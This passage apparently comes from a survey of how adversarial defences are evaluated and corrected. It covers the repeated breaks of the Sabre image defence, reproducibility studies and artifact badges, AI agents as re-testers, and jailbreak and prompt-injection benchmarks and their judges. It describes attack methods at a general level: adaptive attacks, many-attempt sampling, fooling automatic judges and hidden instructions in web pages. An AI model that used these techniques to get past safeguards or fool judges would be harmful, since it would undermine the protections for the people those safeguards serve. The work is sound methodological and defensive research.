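With the corrected gradient, every attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded, though on a network that Carlini had to train himself. On MNIST, where this release rounds each pixel to pure black or white, only 21% of attacks succeeded. Rounding explains the lower rate, because a black pixel that an attacker raises from 0 to 0.3 rounds back to 0. An earlier study of rounding alone found a 13% success rate, so the rest of Sabre seems to have weakened the defense slightly.

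The designers replied that CIFAR-10 needed a further adjustment. Carlini sent six emails over six weeks and approached the conference's programme chairs, but got no code, so he published his attack on 6 May 2024. Three weeks later the designers released a version with a patch of about 300 lines and a trained CIFAR-10 network. The new rounding had no gradient, so PGD made no progress and accuracy appeared to be 90%. Carlini broke this version on the day it came out.

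The fourth release, from 4 June, couldn't reproduce the published figure. When Carlini ran the supplied PGD attack unmodified, accuracy on the designers' own CIFAR-10 network rose to 100%, whereas the paper had reported 93%. The MNIST network no longer worked even without an attack. The designers told him that this version matched their original experiments, which contradicts their earlier insistence that rounding was a necessary component left out of the first release by accident. Since following the gradient made the network more accurate, Carlini tried the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 4%. He can only guess why the gradient pointed the wrong way.

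Carlini sent Diallo and Patras a draft of his criticisms, and he prints their reply in full. The reply addresses the flaws in the evaluation but not the successive breaks. They objected to his use of GPT-4 because such models make factual errors and their prompts can bias them. That worry is reasonable, but Carlini had checked both points himself, and both are easy to verify.

They said accuracy rose under attack because Sabre filters more strongly when there is more noise, and that the original recordings must have contained noise too. But an attack that makes a model more accurate doesn't test its robustness. They accepted that the theory about the budget of 0.5 was sound, but said it didn't guarantee that any attack would find the necessary changes. An attack doesn't have to search for them, though, because it can just paint the image grey.

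The dispute was partly about the meaning of "adaptive attacks". Sabre's designers used the term for choosing the best of several standard attacks for each image, and they regarded attacks designed specifically for Sabre as future work. They also considered gradient-free attacks to be outside their threat model. Carlini answered that an attacker who has the gradient can always ignore it. As for the weak adversarial-training baseline, the designers said they had trained it with seven-step PGD instead of the usual 40 steps. This may explain some of the gap, but it still means they compared Sabre with an unusually weak version of its main competitor.

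(The emails are private, so outsiders have only Carlini's account of them. Anyone can check the code, the changes to the attack and the resulting accuracy.)

### Machine-learning code at security conferences

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, ran code from the same kind of venue on a much larger scale. They collected 744 papers that use machine learning, published between 2013 and 2022 at IEEE S&P and the three other leading security conferences, and found code for 298. They allowed up to an hour to get each program working and ten hours to train a model where necessary. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published one.

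Of the 298 programs, 56% didn't run and 20% gave the published results. Most of the others ran but lacked files, settings or usable output, including one that printed only "DONE!". The counts for the four conferences add up to 302, so the percentages may be slightly off. The programs that gave the published results account for about 8% of all 744 papers.

The code failed for much the same reasons as in AutoAdvExBench. Missing or outdated library versions were the most common problem, and Olszewski and colleagues found code from as late as 2022 that relied on an obsolete version of TensorFlow. Only 17% of the programs came with a trained model, which is needed to re-test a robustness claim on the original weights.

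The 20% isn't directly comparable to AutoAdvExBench's 22%. Olszewski and colleagues included subjects such as password guessing and malware detection, gave each program less time, and required matching results. They also didn't check whether the code was correct, and they note in a footnote that "bad code that leads to erroneous claims will propagate throughout a reproducibility study". If Sabre's first release had been in their sample and had reproduced the published figures, it would have counted as a success.

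Two later studies also found that much code was missing or hard to use. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, examined 2,009 papers from across security research at four other conferences. They found code or data for 579, could run 35% of these, and judged 3.9% of all the papers reproducible. They also found 56 dead links, more than half of them in papers from the previous four years. Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, surveyed 35 machine-learning defences, including some for privacy and fairness. About 30% had no public code, and the team got 11 working in a framework for combining defences. Some code could run by itself but not fit that framework, so 11 out of 35 understates how many worked.

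### What artifact evaluators check

Many security conferences now run artifact evaluation, in which a committee examines the code and data behind accepted papers and awards badges. An "available" badge means the material is public, a "functional" badge means the code runs and is adequately documented, and a "reproduced" badge means the evaluators obtained the paper's main results.

The lowest badge, for availability, sets no requirements for functionality, correctness or documentation, according to secartifacts, a website that hosts the rules and results for several conferences. For the 2026 conference, USENIX Security's *Submission instructions* make the availability check mandatory for accepted papers and leave the other two badges optional.

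For the higher badges, IEEE S&P has its committee read the authors' instructions and judge whether the material meets the criteria. According to secartifacts' *Call for Artifacts*, evaluators at NDSS, another of the four leading conferences, first build the program and run a small example, and can ask the authors anonymously for help. NDSS expects mainly experienced graduate students and postdocs to volunteer, and estimates 10 to 15 hours of work for two reviews, according to its *Call for AEC Members*. Designing an attack on an unfamiliar defence can take longer.

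These are the results for three conferences. Olszewski and colleagues give the 2022 figures in their first study, and the 2026 figures come from secartifacts' *Results* page for NDSS and secartifacts' *Results* page for IEEE S&P:

| Conference | Available | Functional | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2022 | 107 | 98 | 65 |
| NDSS 2026 | 112 | 97 | 70 |
| IEEE S&P 2026 | 56 | 46 | 37 |

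The numbers cover every kind of security research. Authors choose which badges to apply for, so a missing badge doesn't necessarily mean the code failed.

Evaluation seems to make code more likely to run, but the evidence is mixed. Olszewski and colleagues (2023) found no significant difference in how often papers released code before 2020 and from 2020 onwards, when USENIX Security introduced its committee. Only one of the four conferences had a committee during those years, so this comparison could easily have missed an effect. They also followed the instructions for 19 papers with badges and agreed with the committee's decisions on 15. In most of the other four, a package had changed or the public lacked access that the committee had been given. Olszewski and colleagues (2025) found that code evaluated at ACSAC, one of the first conferences to have a committee, was more likely to run,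 though this may be partly because authors with tidy code are more willing to submit it. At WiSec, which introduced its committee in the same year, code did about as well as at two conferences with no committee.

None of this tests the strength of an attack. Suppose an evaluator had received the model of Atzmon and colleagues with a script that runs PGD on the cross-entropy loss. A paper claiming the resulting 79% would have earned the "reproduced" badge, although a different loss lowers the figure to about 40%. To catch the error, the evaluator would have had to change the attack, which isn't part of the job. Olszewski and colleagues also note that artifact committees don't communicate with the paper's reviewers, so an evaluator who suspected a problem would have no regular way to affect whether the paper is accepted.

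### AI agents as re-testers

AutoAdvExBench measures how much of the re-testing AI agents can do. The agent gets a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of those images within the budget. The agent succeeds if these cut the model's accuracy to less than half of what it is without an attack. Besides the 51 real implementations, the benchmark has 24 versions of published defences rewritten as short, easy-to-analyse exercises for a Google self-study course.

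The first two rows below come from the March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*, and the other two from the July 2025 conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025).

| Agent | Real defences | Exercise versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

(The 13% is uncertain. The March version gives the count as 6 of 51 in one place and 9 of 51 in another, which would be 12% or 18%.)

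Carlini and colleagues had the agents work in stages, which shows where they got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to classify images in a form it could attack. It obtained gradients for 22, and succeeded with a one-step attack on 13 and a PGD attack on 11. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never found a correct repair. In one case it made up a gradient by summing the pixel values, which runs without an error but gives no useful direction. Supplying the paper that had already broken a defence didn't significantly improve the success rate.

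Old libraries were an obstacle for the agents, as they are for people. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, mostly because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 11 successes all came from the other 35 defences, a 31% success rate on those. Readers can check individual failures in the logs on the website *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*.

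An agent can succeed on this benchmark without refuting a defence's published claim. If a defence has 90% accuracy without an attack and its designers claim 40% under attack, an agent that merely confirms the 40% succeeds. If the designers had instead claimed 80%, an agent that lowered accuracy to 50% would refute the claim but fail the benchmark. Carlini and colleagues also warn that they may have used poor settings or simplified versions of some defences, so a success isn't conclusive evidence against the original defence.

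The newest of these models came out in May 2025, and the scores don't reliably show what later models can do. The 2026 studies of automated attacks have turned to language models. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and proposes such automated research as the minimum standard for evaluating defences.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tests ten defences against indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent reads. It uses a language model to improve the hidden instructions over a few attempts. Some defences still protected the agent, especially those that restrict the system around the model instead of relying on prompts or filters. The attacks tended to work best when the user's request was vague.

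### What cheap re-testing would settle

A successful attack by an agent counts as much as one by a person, provided that somebody checks it on the original weights and within the perturbation budget. The March 2025 version of AutoAdvExBench reports that running an agent costs between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model the agent uses. A conference could therefore afford to attack every submitted defence before accepting it. An agent able to remove one faulty line of code would have been enough to break Sabre's first release.

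Failure is much weaker evidence. Suppose that 80% of new defences are breakable and an agent breaks 37% of those. If it fails on a particular defence, the probability that the defence is breakable falls only to

$$\frac{0.8\times0.63}{0.8\times0.63+0.2}\approx 72\%.$$

With an agent that breaks 87% of breakable defences, the probability would fall to about 34%.

*APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, tried AutoDojo's attack with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that it did little better than the original attacks. The paper therefore left it out of the reported tests, and noted that this observation applied only to that attack and that model. Reporting it as a failed adaptive attack would have made it look like stronger evidence than it was.

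An agent also can't test a defence that has no code, and if it retrains a missing model, the result applies to a different network. It couldn't have determined which of Sabre's four releases was the defence in the paper. As with AutoAttack, designers who can run the agent may end up with a defence that stops the agent but not a human attacker.

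## Comparing defences for language models

Much of the research on attacks and defences has moved from image classifiers to language models. Robustness claims for language models usually concern either prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads) or jailbreaks (user requests worded to get help the model should refuse). Papers on both usually report an attack success rate, which is low for a good defence.

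Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that robustness claims are harder to define and evaluate for language models than for image classifiers. Their first reason is that jailbreaks usually lack a perturbation budget, which limits how much an attacker can change the input. An image attacker has to stay close to the original because the right answer depends on the image. Replacing a cat with a dog and getting the label "dog" reveals no flaw in the classifier. A jailbreak has no original to stay close to, and the model should never give the harmful answer, whatever the input, so researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. Some also let the attacker retrain the model, which would make an attack on an image classifier trivial.

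Not every input that produces harmful text is an attack. A user who types in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it hasn't found a weakness. Rando and colleagues point out that there is no accepted standard for excluding such cases.

The output is free text, so a "judge" also has to decide whether it is harmful. The judge can be a person, a rule that searches for phrases such as "I can't help", or another language model. It may mistakenly count a jailbreak as successful, so the measured success rate, unlike the rate for attacks on image models, isn't even a reliable lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Prompt injections are easier to judge, because a test can check directly whether the model did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email.

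### One set of responses, seven success rates

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, measured how much the judge matters. They took 200 responses to jailbreak prompts and 100 examples of harmless exchanges that resemble harmful ones. Three experts labelled each response, agreeing about 95% of the time, and the majority decided. Chao and colleagues then ran six automatic judges on the same 300 responses. Their published error rates correspond to these counts:

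| Judge | Harmful responses flagged (of 110) | Harmless responses flagged (of 190) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 110 | 0 | 36.7% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 100 | 122 | 74.0% |
| HarmBench's judge | 96 | 51 | 49.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 104 | 22 | 42.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98 | 25 | 41.0% |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 19 | 39.7% |
| Llama Guard | 43 | 17 | 20.0% |

If the 300 responses had all come from one attack, a paper using the phrase search would report 74% success and a paper using Llama Guard would report 20%. Even an attack that produced only harmless responses of this kind would score 64% under the phrase search.

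Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general relation. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge flags a share $T$ of harmful responses and a share $F$ of harmless ones, the expected measured rate is

$$T\alpha+F(1-\alpha).$$

A comparison of two models can be unfair even when the same judge scores both, because the judge's errors can differ between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, 50% of each model's responses are harmful, and the judge is 80% accurate on each model. For the first model, it flags 76% of harmful responses and 16% of harmless ones, so the measured rate is 46%. For the second, it flags 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe by 14 percentage points, but the whole difference comes from the judge's errors.

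Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of answering for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. They recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack, which few papers do.

Some judges disagree because they define a successful attack differently. If a model tries to write malicious code and gets it wrong, HarmBench counts the attack as a success, because it is meant to measure the model's willingness and not its skill. Other judges count an attack as successful only if the attacker got something useful. Both definitions are reasonable, but they produce success rates that aren't directly comparable.

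Rankings of the judges themselves also change with the test. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. HarmBench's judge was right on 88.3% of the first set and did better than JailbreakBench's on both, whereas Chao and colleagues had found 78.3% for HarmBench's judge and 90.7% for their own. Mu gave JailbreakBench's instructions to a different language model, and Chao's harmless examples had been especially hard on HarmBench's judge. Either could explain the reversal. (The most accurate judge in Mu's test, JADES, comes from the same paper as the first set of responses. It also did best on the second.)

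An accurate overall rate can hide many wrong verdicts. People labelled 73 of the 330 responses in Mu's second set (22.1%) as successful jailbreaks. The published scores imply that JailbreakBench's judge missed 18 of these and wrongly flagged 30 others. Its verdicts would still give a success rate of 25.8%, a few points too high, because most of its 48 errors cancelled out. On a different attack, the errors might all be in the same direction, which would make the reported rate less accurate.

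### Attempts per request

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so repeated attempts help the attacker, as they do against randomised image defences. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Two models with the same success rate after one attempt per harmful request can have very different rates after 20. If each of 100 requests has an independent 10% chance of success on every attempt, the expected success rate is 10% after one attempt and $1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%$ after 20. If instead 10 of the requests always succeed and the other 90 never do, the rate is 10% after one attempt and still 10% after 20. Readers therefore can't calculate a 20-attempt rate from a published one-attempt rate alone.

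Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that set a success rate from many tries against one from a single try. Huang and colleagues had reported 89% success for their own method on Llama 2 13B Chat, an openly released model, against 31% for an established attack called GCG. Their method generated 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG generated only one. With 392 tries, a request that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Even if the 89% is correct, it isn't evidence that the method is better than GCG.

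Chouldechova and colleagues also tried sending plain requests with no jailbreak. They took 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues and sampled 50 responses to each from Llama 2 7B Chat at a high randomness setting. Counting a request as successful if at least one response was successful, they got a success rate of 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison had scored 88% with about as many attempts. The two studies' judges weren't identical, so the five-point gap isn't exact, but many of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60%. Anyone who reports the best of many attempts should therefore also report the success rate from repeating the plain request.

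Part of that 83% may come from requests that were not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the supposedly harmful requests included questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests about political activities, they thought complying with only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 11.6% of harmless responses, as Llama 3 70B did above, would flag at least one of 20 harmless responses about 92% of the time if its errors were independent. The errors are probably correlated, since a judge that correctly labels one plain refusal will correctly label the next, but they still favour whichever paper allowed more attempts.

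Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, with the same rule for combining attempts, and the requests and the judge must measure that quantity properly. More test data would not fix a failure to meet either condition. The researchers also found that papers frequently define success ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the released code, so readers often can't check the first condition.

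### Three attempts at a standard

In 2024, three groups published benchmarks meant to make jailbreak results comparable. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) standardised the whole test. JailbreakBench (Chao and colleagues, 2024) was built around a public store of attack prompts. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) concentrated on the judge.

| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT |
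|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 510, including 110 with images | 100, each with a harmless counterpart | 313 |
| Judge | Llama 2 13B, retrained for the task | Llama 3 70B with fixed instructions | A language model with a scoring guide, or a small retrained model |
| Verdict | Yes or no | Yes or no | Score from 0 to 1 |

Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers. Those papers hadn't standardised the length of the model's response, and changing it altered success rates by up to 30% under the older phrase-matching judges. HarmBench therefore fixes the length at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). For copyrighted text, it replaces the judge with a program that checks whether the passage appears in the response.

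HarmBench ran 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model was weak against at least one attack. Testing a defence against only two or three attacks can therefore give almost any result, depending on which attacks are chosen. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones in the same family, but robustness differed greatly between families.

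JailbreakBench records the prompt, response and verdict for each request, along with the attack's settings and the number of queries it used. Its leaderboard uses RobustBench's code. Unlike HarmBench, JailbreakBench doesn't standardise attacks, because Chao and colleagues expect a good attack to differ from one defence to the next. They forbid submissions from using the benchmark's own judge, since an attack tuned to that judge could exploit its mistakes. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence would also gain an advantage by filtering outputs with a model similar to the judge, because it would block exactly the responses that the judge can recognise.

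The harmless counterparts help identify defences that refuse too much, since a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Chao and colleagues flag any defence that refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests, which is a very generous limit. Llama 2 resisted three of their four attacks almost completely but refused over 60% of the harmless requests. Vicuna, another open model, refused 9% and was far easier to attack.

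Their first results for defences deserve the same caution as those for the image defences of 2017. They found prompts that worked on the undefended model and reused them on the defended one. They call this possibly the simplest kind of evaluation and say it gives only a lower bound on what a tailored attack would achieve.

HarmBench and JailbreakBench give very different success rates for GCG on Llama 2 7B Chat. Mazeika and colleagues report 31.8% in HarmBench, and Chao and colleagues report 3% in JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues describe their GCG figures as "slightly lower" than earlier ones, mainly because of harder requests and a stricter judge, but here the difference is about tenfold. JailbreakBench also limits responses to 150 tokens by default. If GCG succeeded 6% of the time against a defended model, the defence would look excellent compared with 31.8% but useless compared with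 3%.

Souly and colleagues set out to measure whether a successful jailbreak gives the attacker anything of value. Their judge first decides whether the model refused. If it didn't, the judge rates how specific and how convincing the response is, and the score is

$$(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2},$$

with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A response that is fairly specific (0.75) but not very convincing (0.25) scores 0.5, where a phrase search would count a full success.

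The StrongREJECT paper tested its judge against the median ratings of five people paid to rate 1,361 responses. Searching for refusal phrases overstated the average score by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four other judges built on language models overstated it by between 0.15 and 0.35, and OpenAI's moderation tool understated it by 0.16. HarmBench's judge and the version of StrongREJECT with a scoring guide were both within about 0.01 of the human average.

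Souly and colleagues scored 37 jailbreaks on three models, and most did much worse than the papers introducing them had claimed. One earlier paper had reported 43% success against GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and gave a truncated response as an example. Souly and colleagues repeated this attack, read the full responses and found them mostly empty or incoherent.

"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" reports two tests of the hypothesis that jailbreaks make models less capable. In the first, a model without safety training, which answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak, gave worse answers when one was used. In the second, GPT-4o did worse on ordinary multiple-choice questions when the same kinds of jailbreaks were applied to them. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to reduce performance the most.

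This doesn't mean the models were safe. On GPT-4o, the best single jailbreak averaged 0.74, and choosing the best jailbreak for each request gave 0.95. The second number corresponds to the image-by-image count for classifiers.

Researchers were still using all three benchmarks' judges in 2026. Mu's September paper lists them among six that recur in recent work, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends HarmBench for repeated rounds of safety training. Continued use doesn't show that a judge is maintained, because a downloaded copy keeps working after its designers stop updating it. Mu's test still used the HarmBench judge built on Llama 2. The four models in JailbreakBench's original tests date from early 2024 or before, so those results are a poor guide to current systems.

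### Twelve defences re-tested

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the closest counterpart to the re-tests of image defences. It tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, chosen to cover a wide range of techniques, with attacks adapted to each. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve. In the re-test, the rate was above 90% for most, and none proved robust. One defence went from a reported 2% to 96%. A detector that resisted better than similar ones still failed 71% of the time.

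The cause was again weak testing. Many designers had tested their defences on a fixed collection of old attack prompts, or with general-purpose attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

They warn against using their figures to rank the defences. Each test followed the original paper's set-up where possible, so the tasks, models and definition of success vary. For one defence, the figure is the attacker's accuracy at making the model do a different task. For another, the figure was 76% when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew everything. The twelve defences, like the thirteen image defences of 2020, aren't a random sample.

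Nasr and colleagues found that automatic judges can be fooled in much the same way as the models they assess, so an attack that searches for a high score may fool the judge instead of defeating the defence. They checked every successful attack by hand to rule this out, which makes their result more trustworthy than a purely automatic one, but it also takes more work to repeat.

### When the model changes

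Many of the most important language models run only on their owners' computers, so outsiders can't download the weights to repeat a test, and the owners can change or withdraw the models. Rando and colleagues note that companies often update models without announcing it, sometimes in response to a published attack. Companies may also put filters around a model, in which case outsiders can't tell which part of the system stopped an attack.

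Chao and colleagues tested AIM, the most popular template on Jailbreak Chat, a website where people shared prompts. It succeeded on 90% of requests with Vicuna and on none with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They think OpenAI had probably patched its models because the template was so well known. If so, success rates measured before the patch can no longer be reproduced. The website has also gone offline. The evidence for a patch is indirect, however. AIM also scored zero on Llama 2, whose weights anyone can keep, so a model may resist the template simply because of its original training.

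A hosted judge causes the same problem. If GPT-4 scored the responses and OpenAI later changes the model, the same responses may get different scores. Mazeika et al. and Chao et al. both chose judges with public weights partly for this reason, although GPT-4 was almost as accurate in Chao et al.'s comparison.

JailbreakBench's stored responses solve part of the problem. When a model is no longer available, researchers can still apply a better judge to its responses and correct the attack's success rate. But they can't try a stronger attack on it, so a defence tested only on that model permanently keeps its last figure, however weak the test was.

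Attack code also goes missing or stops working with newer software. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) addresses this by rebuilding attacks from the papers that describe them. One part of the system plans, writes and checks a program for each attack, a second supplies a common framework for attacks and defences, and a third runs the tests with fixed requests, settings and judging. This removes many of the differences that make separate papers hard to compare. But a rebuilt attack is a new implementation, so if it does worse than the original paper claimed, the paper may have overstated its result or the rebuilt version may have missed a detail of the attack.

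### Is the problem really harder?

Rando and colleagues conclude that another decade of work could pass without meaningful progress. One of the objections they discuss is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images robustly, because a classifier has to label some images "guacamole" and others not, while a language model just has to never produce certain outputs. They reply that the same dangerous knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.

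Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder than older ones to break with typical attacks. They doubt that this holds for the strongest attacks, and unreliable tests make it difficult to find out. An automatic search usually finds better attacks than a person would when the inputs are images, but skilled people still often do better than the programs against language models, so a defender can't just run a standard attack and trust the result.

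A third objection is that the field has finally turned to real security problems, after years of studying tiny pixel changes that few attackers would bother with. Rando and colleagues agree that showing a real system can cause harm is worthwhile, even without a precise definition of harm. For scientific comparison, though, they want researchers to work on narrower problems with strict rules. They mention, for example, limiting the attacker to adding a prefix of fixed length. This limit would be as artificial as the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, but two papers using it would at least test their defences against the same set of attacks.

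## What happens to a defence paper after it is broken

Researchers who break a defence usually write to its designers, who may reply but seldom correct the original paper. Adversarial logit pairing, an image defence from 2018, is a typical case, and it also shows how hard it can be to decide what a correction should contain.

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow trained a network to give similar class scores to an image and to an attacked copy of it. On ImageNet, at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy against attacks aimed at a particular wrong class, compared with 1.5% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the network the designers had released in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the designers' code lowered accuracy considerably. With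 up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time.

In private correspondence, the designers accepted the re-test's figure of 0.6% for the public weights, but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures, including the 27.9%, came from other networks. They hadn't released those networks and were still investigating them when the re-test came out, so outsiders couldn't check the 27.9%.

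Three months later, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) published a second re-test, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They pointed out that the first had covered only one network, trained without adversarial training, although the designers mainly recommended combining logit pairing with adversarial training, so they trained that combination themselves. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it kept 16.5% accuracy under attack, against 16.3% for adversarial training alone, a difference of two images out of the 1,000 tested. On CIFAR-10, their best logit-pairing network kept 10.7%, against 7.3% for the best with adversarial training alone, but they couldn't tell whether the network was really more robust or the attack only had a harder search.

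The original paper also proposed two methods that need less computation, and these did much worse. On MNIST, the accuracy under attack of a network trained with one of them fell from 70.6% to 5.0% when the attack used more and larger steps and 10,000 restarts. An accurate correction would need separate entries for the released network, the unreleased ones, the combination with adversarial training and the two methods that need less computation, because most of these are broken but it is not clear that all are.

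### How often anyone corrects the record

Researchers had publicly broken around 40 white-box defences by about 2020, according to a rough count by Florian Tramèr. This had led to one retraction before publication and one amended preprint, so about 5% had any formal correction. These figures come second-hand from a repost of his slides, and there doesn't seem to be a newer count. The number of broken defences has certainly grown since. Carlini wrote in 2024 that he had himself broken over 30 published defences and another dozen or so unpublished ones.

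Putting that count together with the individual cases gives a rough picture of what is customary:

| Step | How usual it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Re-testers contact the designers | Customary | Logit pairing, Sabre, the thirteen defences of 2020 |
| Designers reply | Common, mostly in private | Logit pairing |
| Designers change the code or the defence | Occasional | Sabre's later releases |
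| Designers add a note to the code repository | Unknown, as nobody seems to have counted | – |
| Designers amend the preprint | Rare | One in Tramèr's count |
| The venue publishes a correction | Rare | None in Tramèr's count |
| Designers or venue retract the paper | Rare | One in Tramèr's count, before publication |

Machine-learning conferences have almost no procedure for correcting or withdrawing a defence paper after it is broken. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) write in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that the largest conferences have no editorial board that could remove a flawed paper after acceptance and no way to attach an erratum. Nobody can compel researchers to withdraw a paper, and they rarely do so voluntarily, even after admitting a mistake. The closest thing to an official notice is a public comment on the review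 site that ICLR uses, and few people read those comments.

Other publishers have formal procedures for correcting or withdrawing papers. ACM, a professional society that publishes many computing journals and conference proceedings, has a written policy covering withdrawal, correction, retraction and removal, and an appeals process.

Retraction would often be the wrong remedy for a broken defence. If the designers honestly reported what their attack achieved, the measurement is still true and only the conclusion about robustness is wrong. The paper may also contain results that later work relies on, such as ME-Net's figures for other people's methods. A dated correction giving the new figure and the model weights it applies to would be more useful to most readers.

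### Why weak evaluations get published

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, published in February 2020 as the study of thirteen defences came out, Carlini (2020) suggested three causes: defences are difficult to evaluate properly, there are too few qualified reviewers, and designers gain nothing by breaking their own work. He offered these as impressions, and the evidence for them is uneven.

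There is a good case that defences are hard to evaluate. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences, even though ten of the papers had included an adaptive attack. Carlini worried most about designers who had argued at length, and wrongly, that their defences did more than obstruct gradient descent. Even experienced attackers can misjudge a defence at first, as Tramèr's team did with Yin and colleagues' detectors. But difficulty is a poor excuse for Sabre, whose evaluation failed because of one line of code, or for the designers of language-model defences who only tested them against old attack prompts.

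Carlini estimated that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each recently received between 50 and 100 defence papers. If a conference receives 75, and each has a 5% chance of getting no reviewer who can judge its evaluation, the chance that at least one paper gets no such reviewer is $1-0.95^{75}\approx 98\%$, and the average number of such papers is almost four. The pressure on reviewers has grown since then. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a figure of more than 27,000 submissions to NeurIPS in 2025, and say that finding a deep flaw usually takes much longer than the few weeks reviewers have.

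Some accepted papers contain errors that a reviewer with no experience of attacks could find in an hour. In 2023, the year before Sabre, IEEE S&P accepted a defence paper that reported an attack success rate of about 30% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Carlini points out that an attacker with a budget of 1 can replace any image with any other. The same paper claimed robustness on MNIST against an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of the image, which contains nearly all the digit. Carlini allows that the reviewers may have been overworked rather than unqualified, and overwork is more likely here because the arithmetic is so simple.

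The third cause is the hardest to test. In Carlini's view, somebody who spends six months building a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish. He thinks researchers have limited time and little reason to spend it on attacks, but he doesn't accuse anyone of a deliberately weak evaluation. Nearly all the errors in published figures favour the defence, but this is very weak evidence of bias, since any mistake that weakens an attack raises the figure. Errors in baselines would be better evidence because they can make a new defence look better or worse. The Sabre paper understated its main competitor's results, while Chernyak and colleagues made their own method look worse by copying ME-Net's old figures. It would take a much larger collection of such errors to show a bias.

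Few people correct the published figures after a defence is broken, perhaps because re-testing earns little credit. Studies that broke many defences at once appeared at leading conferences, Athalye and colleagues' at ICML and Tramèr and colleagues' at NeurIPS. Breaks of a single defence tend to appear in less prominent places. Engstrom and colleagues posted theirs as a preprint, Mosbach and colleagues presented theirs at a workshop, and Carlini published his attack on Sabre as a preprint and a blog post, though these researchers may not have tried to publish anywhere more prominent. Schaeffer and colleagues report that a critique published in the online journal Distill has 2% as many citations as the well-known paper on adversarial examples it criticises. They concede that much of their case rests on anecdotes and personal experience.

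By 2024 Carlini thought hundreds of people, if not thousands, could break defences like Sabre, and he was surprised that dozens weren't racing to do it. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke a newly accepted defence from one of the four leading security conferences before his own attack was online. He left out machine-learning conferences because they accept too many defences. If he is right about how many people could break these defences, lack of reward explains the scarcity of re-tests better than lack of skill.

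### The complaint from the other side

Some researchers think that defences get too little encouragement rather than too little scrutiny. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and privacy, mostly "systematization of knowledge" papers. Zhang sorted the cited papers by main contribution, excluded those that were neither attack nor defence, and merged duplicates, which left 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Zhang also examined 21 other surveys and could calculate a ratio for 15 of them, which averaged 2.15 to 1.

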